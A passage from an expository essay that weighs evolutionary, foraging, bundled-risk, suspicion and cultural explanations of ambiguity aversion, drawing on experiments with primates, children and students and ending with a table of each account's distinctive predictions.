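Experience may also explain why *Non-human primates use combined rules when deciding under ambiguity* (Romain, Broihanne and colleagues, 2021) reports no such avoidance. The researchers tested 30 capuchins, macaques, orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos, all of which had played a similar game before. Each animal received a medium-sized cracker and could trade it for the contents of one of six cups, which held larger or smaller crackers. In some trials the experimenter covered two of the cups. No species avoided gambling in these trials, and the animals gambled often if they could see at least two large crackers.

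Some of the animals may not have registered the ambiguity. Capuchins and bonobos ignored the covered cups, and only chimpanzees and orangutans consistently used the order of the other crackers to work out what was under a cover. The study also had only four to seven animals per species, too few to show much about differences between species.

The design of a task can affect an animal's choices as much as its species does. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that tiny stakes, rapid repetition and learning from experience make monkeys seek risks. Animals may also choose an unknown option to learn about it. *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains* describes earlier experiments in which macaques chose informative options even when the information could not improve their later rewards.

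### Children who prefer the familiar

People can prefer the familiar without being averse to ambiguity. Li, Brannon and Huettel (2015), in *Children do not exhibit ambiguity aversion despite intact familiarity bias*, tested 42 children aged eight and nine and 40 young adults. Each gamble was a bar divided into red and blue, and the size of each part showed the chance of a large or small prize. For ambiguous gambles, a grey block hid some or all of the bar. Adults chose the fully visible bar 59.5 per cent of the time and would pay more for visible bars than for ambiguous ones. Children chose it 51.1 per cent of the time, close to chance, and would pay about the same for both.

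The children could also win tokens by guessing the last word on a random page of a book. They preferred to bet on a copy of *Harry Potter* they recognised, even when the alternative was a foreign edition of the same story. So a preference for familiar things doesn't automatically produce ambiguity aversion, at least at that age.

The age difference could arise because people learn ambiguity aversion from their culture, or because selection favoured a trait that develops late. Haux and colleagues found that chimpanzees, which have no schooling, were also most willing to choose the ambiguous urn in childhood.

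### Foraging for a required amount

One adaptive explanation starts with an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive. Suppose two patches both yield 600 calories a day on average, but one varies more. If the animal needs 500 calories a day, it should choose the steadier patch, because the other will more often yield too little. If it needs 700, it should choose the more variable patch, because the steadier one will seldom yield enough.

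Rode, Cosmides and colleagues (1999) suggest in *When and why do people avoid unknown probabilities in decisions under uncertainty?* that people treat unknown odds as a sign of variable results. If so, people should avoid unknown odds when their needs are modest and prefer them when they need more than the average result would give them.

To test this, they asked 31 students to choose between two boxes, each with 100 black and white balls, for ten draws with replacement. One box had a known mix. For the other, the experimenters would pick one of the 101 possible mixes at random. Students who drew enough black balls went on to another draw, which gave them an even chance of winning $20. The table shows the choices when the known box held 50 black balls.

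| Black balls needed | Chance of success with the known box | Chance of success with the unknown box | Students who chose the known box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 97% |
| 4 | 83% | 64% | 94% |
| 5 | 62% | 55% | 78% |
| 6 | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| 7 | 17% | 36% | 33% |

The students faced 20 such choices, which varied in the known box and the number of balls needed. The difference between the two boxes' chances of success accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in how many students chose each box. But the five choices in the table are the best test, because the known box is half black in each, and only then do the two boxes have the same average. In these five, a clear majority chose the unknown box only when they needed seven balls.

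Need could not explain all of the aversion. Rode and colleagues' figures imply that about 58 per cent of students would have chosen the known box if both had been equally likely to succeed.

The option with unknown odds usually also has more variable results, but another of their experiments reversed this. German school students could blindly pick one of two boxes, one holding only black balls and the other only white, and draw ten balls from it, so they would win on every draw or on none. Or they could draw from a box with a randomly chosen mix. Although the first option had a known chance of one half, 23 of the 34 students chose the unknown mix. In a control group choosing between an ordinary half-black box and an unknown mix, 14 of 20 preferred the known box. These students seem to have avoided variable totals rather than unknown odds.

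### A habit for bundled risks

Halevy and Feltkamp also attribute ambiguity aversion to variation in totals. Alice, the bettor in their example, avoids the unknown urn because she is averse to risk and expects draws to come in pairs. Their explanation doesn't involve a required amount, so it predicts that ambiguity aversion will reverse only if need makes people seek risk.

Halevy and Feltkamp's explanation makes a distinctive prediction about a third urn, whose balls are either all red or all black, with equal probability. Over two draws, a bet on red from this urn pays nothing or $200, each with probability 1/2. Alice likes this even less than the unknown urn, because her winnings would vary more. A maxmin agent who treats known odds in the usual way would value the third urn the same as the one with 50 red and 50 black balls. According to Halevy and Feltkamp, an experiment by Halevy found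 strong support both for indifference between those two urns and for Alice's ranking. Their explanation therefore seems to fit some people and not others.

It also limits how strong the aversion can be. Suppose a box holds anywhere from 20 to 80 winning balls out of 100, with every number equally likely. Over two draws, the chance of winning both is about 28 per cent, and so is the chance of winning neither. For a box with exactly 40 winning balls, those chances are 16 and 36 per cent. Anyone who thinks in pairs of draws should therefore prefer the unknown box.

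Rode and colleagues' students valued the boxes the other way round. For a single draw with a $10 prize, they would sell a bet on the box with exactly 40 winning balls for $4.82 on average, and a bet on the unknown box for $4.35. In a second experiment the prices were $5.10 and $4.42. Each comparison is between separate groups of 17 to 20 students, so the results aren't decisive, but they suggest that pairs of draws are not enough to explain what people do. A habit suited to larger bundles of draws would permit a stronger aversion.

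Halevy and Feltkamp acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that a person who faces several draws might bet on a different colour each time. If Alice bets once on red and once on black from the unknown urn, she wins nothing with probability 1/6, $100 with probability 2/3 and $200 with probability 1/6. For the known urn, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. She should then prefer the unknown urn. The habit makes sense only where people cannot spread their bets like this, as with the parts of a used car.

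Both explanations are compatible with precise beliefs. Alice has a precise belief, and Rode and colleagues' students could have had one too, because they knew that the experimenters would choose the mix at random. Support for these explanations is therefore not evidence that selection favoured imprecise beliefs.

### From a common habit to past selection

Selection requires that people inherit ambiguity aversion and that it affects how many descendants or imitators they have, and none of these experiments measured either. Haux and colleagues cite evidence that genes influence people's willingness to take risks, but Li and colleagues report that attitudes to risk and to ambiguity are correlated only in some conditions, or not at all.

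Ambiguity aversion could instead be a by-product of another trait, such as wariness of unfamiliar things. In the adaptive explanations, aversion to a single unknown draw is also a by-product. On both accounts, people in Ellsberg's experiment apply a rule that works for repeated or bundled risks to a case where it doesn't work. The accounts differ on which rule this is and whether selection or learning produced it.

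Rode and colleagues favour an evolved rule, partly because the correct calculation is so complicated that people would be unlikely to learn it from experience. This is weak evidence, since people could learn to take chances when they are falling short without calculating anything.

Suspicion may also cause ambiguity aversion. Whoever offers a bet may know more about it than the person taking it, and someone used to such offers may stay wary even when there is nothing to fear. Halevy and Feltkamp attribute such an explanation to Morris, but object that suspicion gives no reason to avoid the unknown urn if the bettor can choose either colour. In an earlier study by Rode, people chose the winning colour themselves and still expected the unknown box to contain fewer winning balls than average.

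Suspicion may matter more when the uncertainty comes from another individual. *The Unfinished Mind*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that chimpanzees in one experiment were less likely to choose an uncertain option when it depended on a partner than when it depended on a machine. The difference disappeared in a second experiment, in which the chimpanzees had learned the odds.

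Culture is the hardest alternative explanation to assess, because cultural transmission can itself involve selection. Selection favoured the habit of avoiding unknown odds if people copied it from others who prospered because of it, but not necessarily if they learned it from parents or teachers regardless of how well it worked.

All these explanations predict that many people will avoid unknown odds, so we can't tell which is right just by observing that they do. We can distinguish between the explanations by testing their more specific predictions.

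| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging for a need | People prefer unknown odds when they need more than the average | Rode and colleagues found this, though weakly when the averages were equal |
| Habit for bundled risks | People also dislike an urn that a fair lottery makes all red or all black | True of some people |
| By-product of wariness | Aversion fades once the option is familiar, even if the odds are still unknown | Apes' aversion faded, but they may have learned the odds; children were wary without being ambiguity averse |
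| Suspicion | Aversion disappears if nobody could have rigged the bet | Students undervalued boxes filled at random |
| Culture | Aversion varies with upbringing and is absent in other species | Two studies found it in apes, and a third found no avoidance in six primate species |

Haux and colleagues conclude that the main features of human risk preference, including ambiguity aversion, seem to arise independently of human culture. If the apes were responding to unknown odds, the results count against a purely cultural explanation. They don't show that the shared behaviour is an adaptation, because apes and people could also have inherited a general wariness or learned the behaviour from similar experiences.

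Family studies could test whether ambiguity aversion is heritable. Comparing adopted children with their biological and adoptive parents would help separate the effects of genes and upbringing. Researchers could also check whether ambiguity-averse people have more surviving children, but a link today would not show that there was one when ambiguity aversion first spread.
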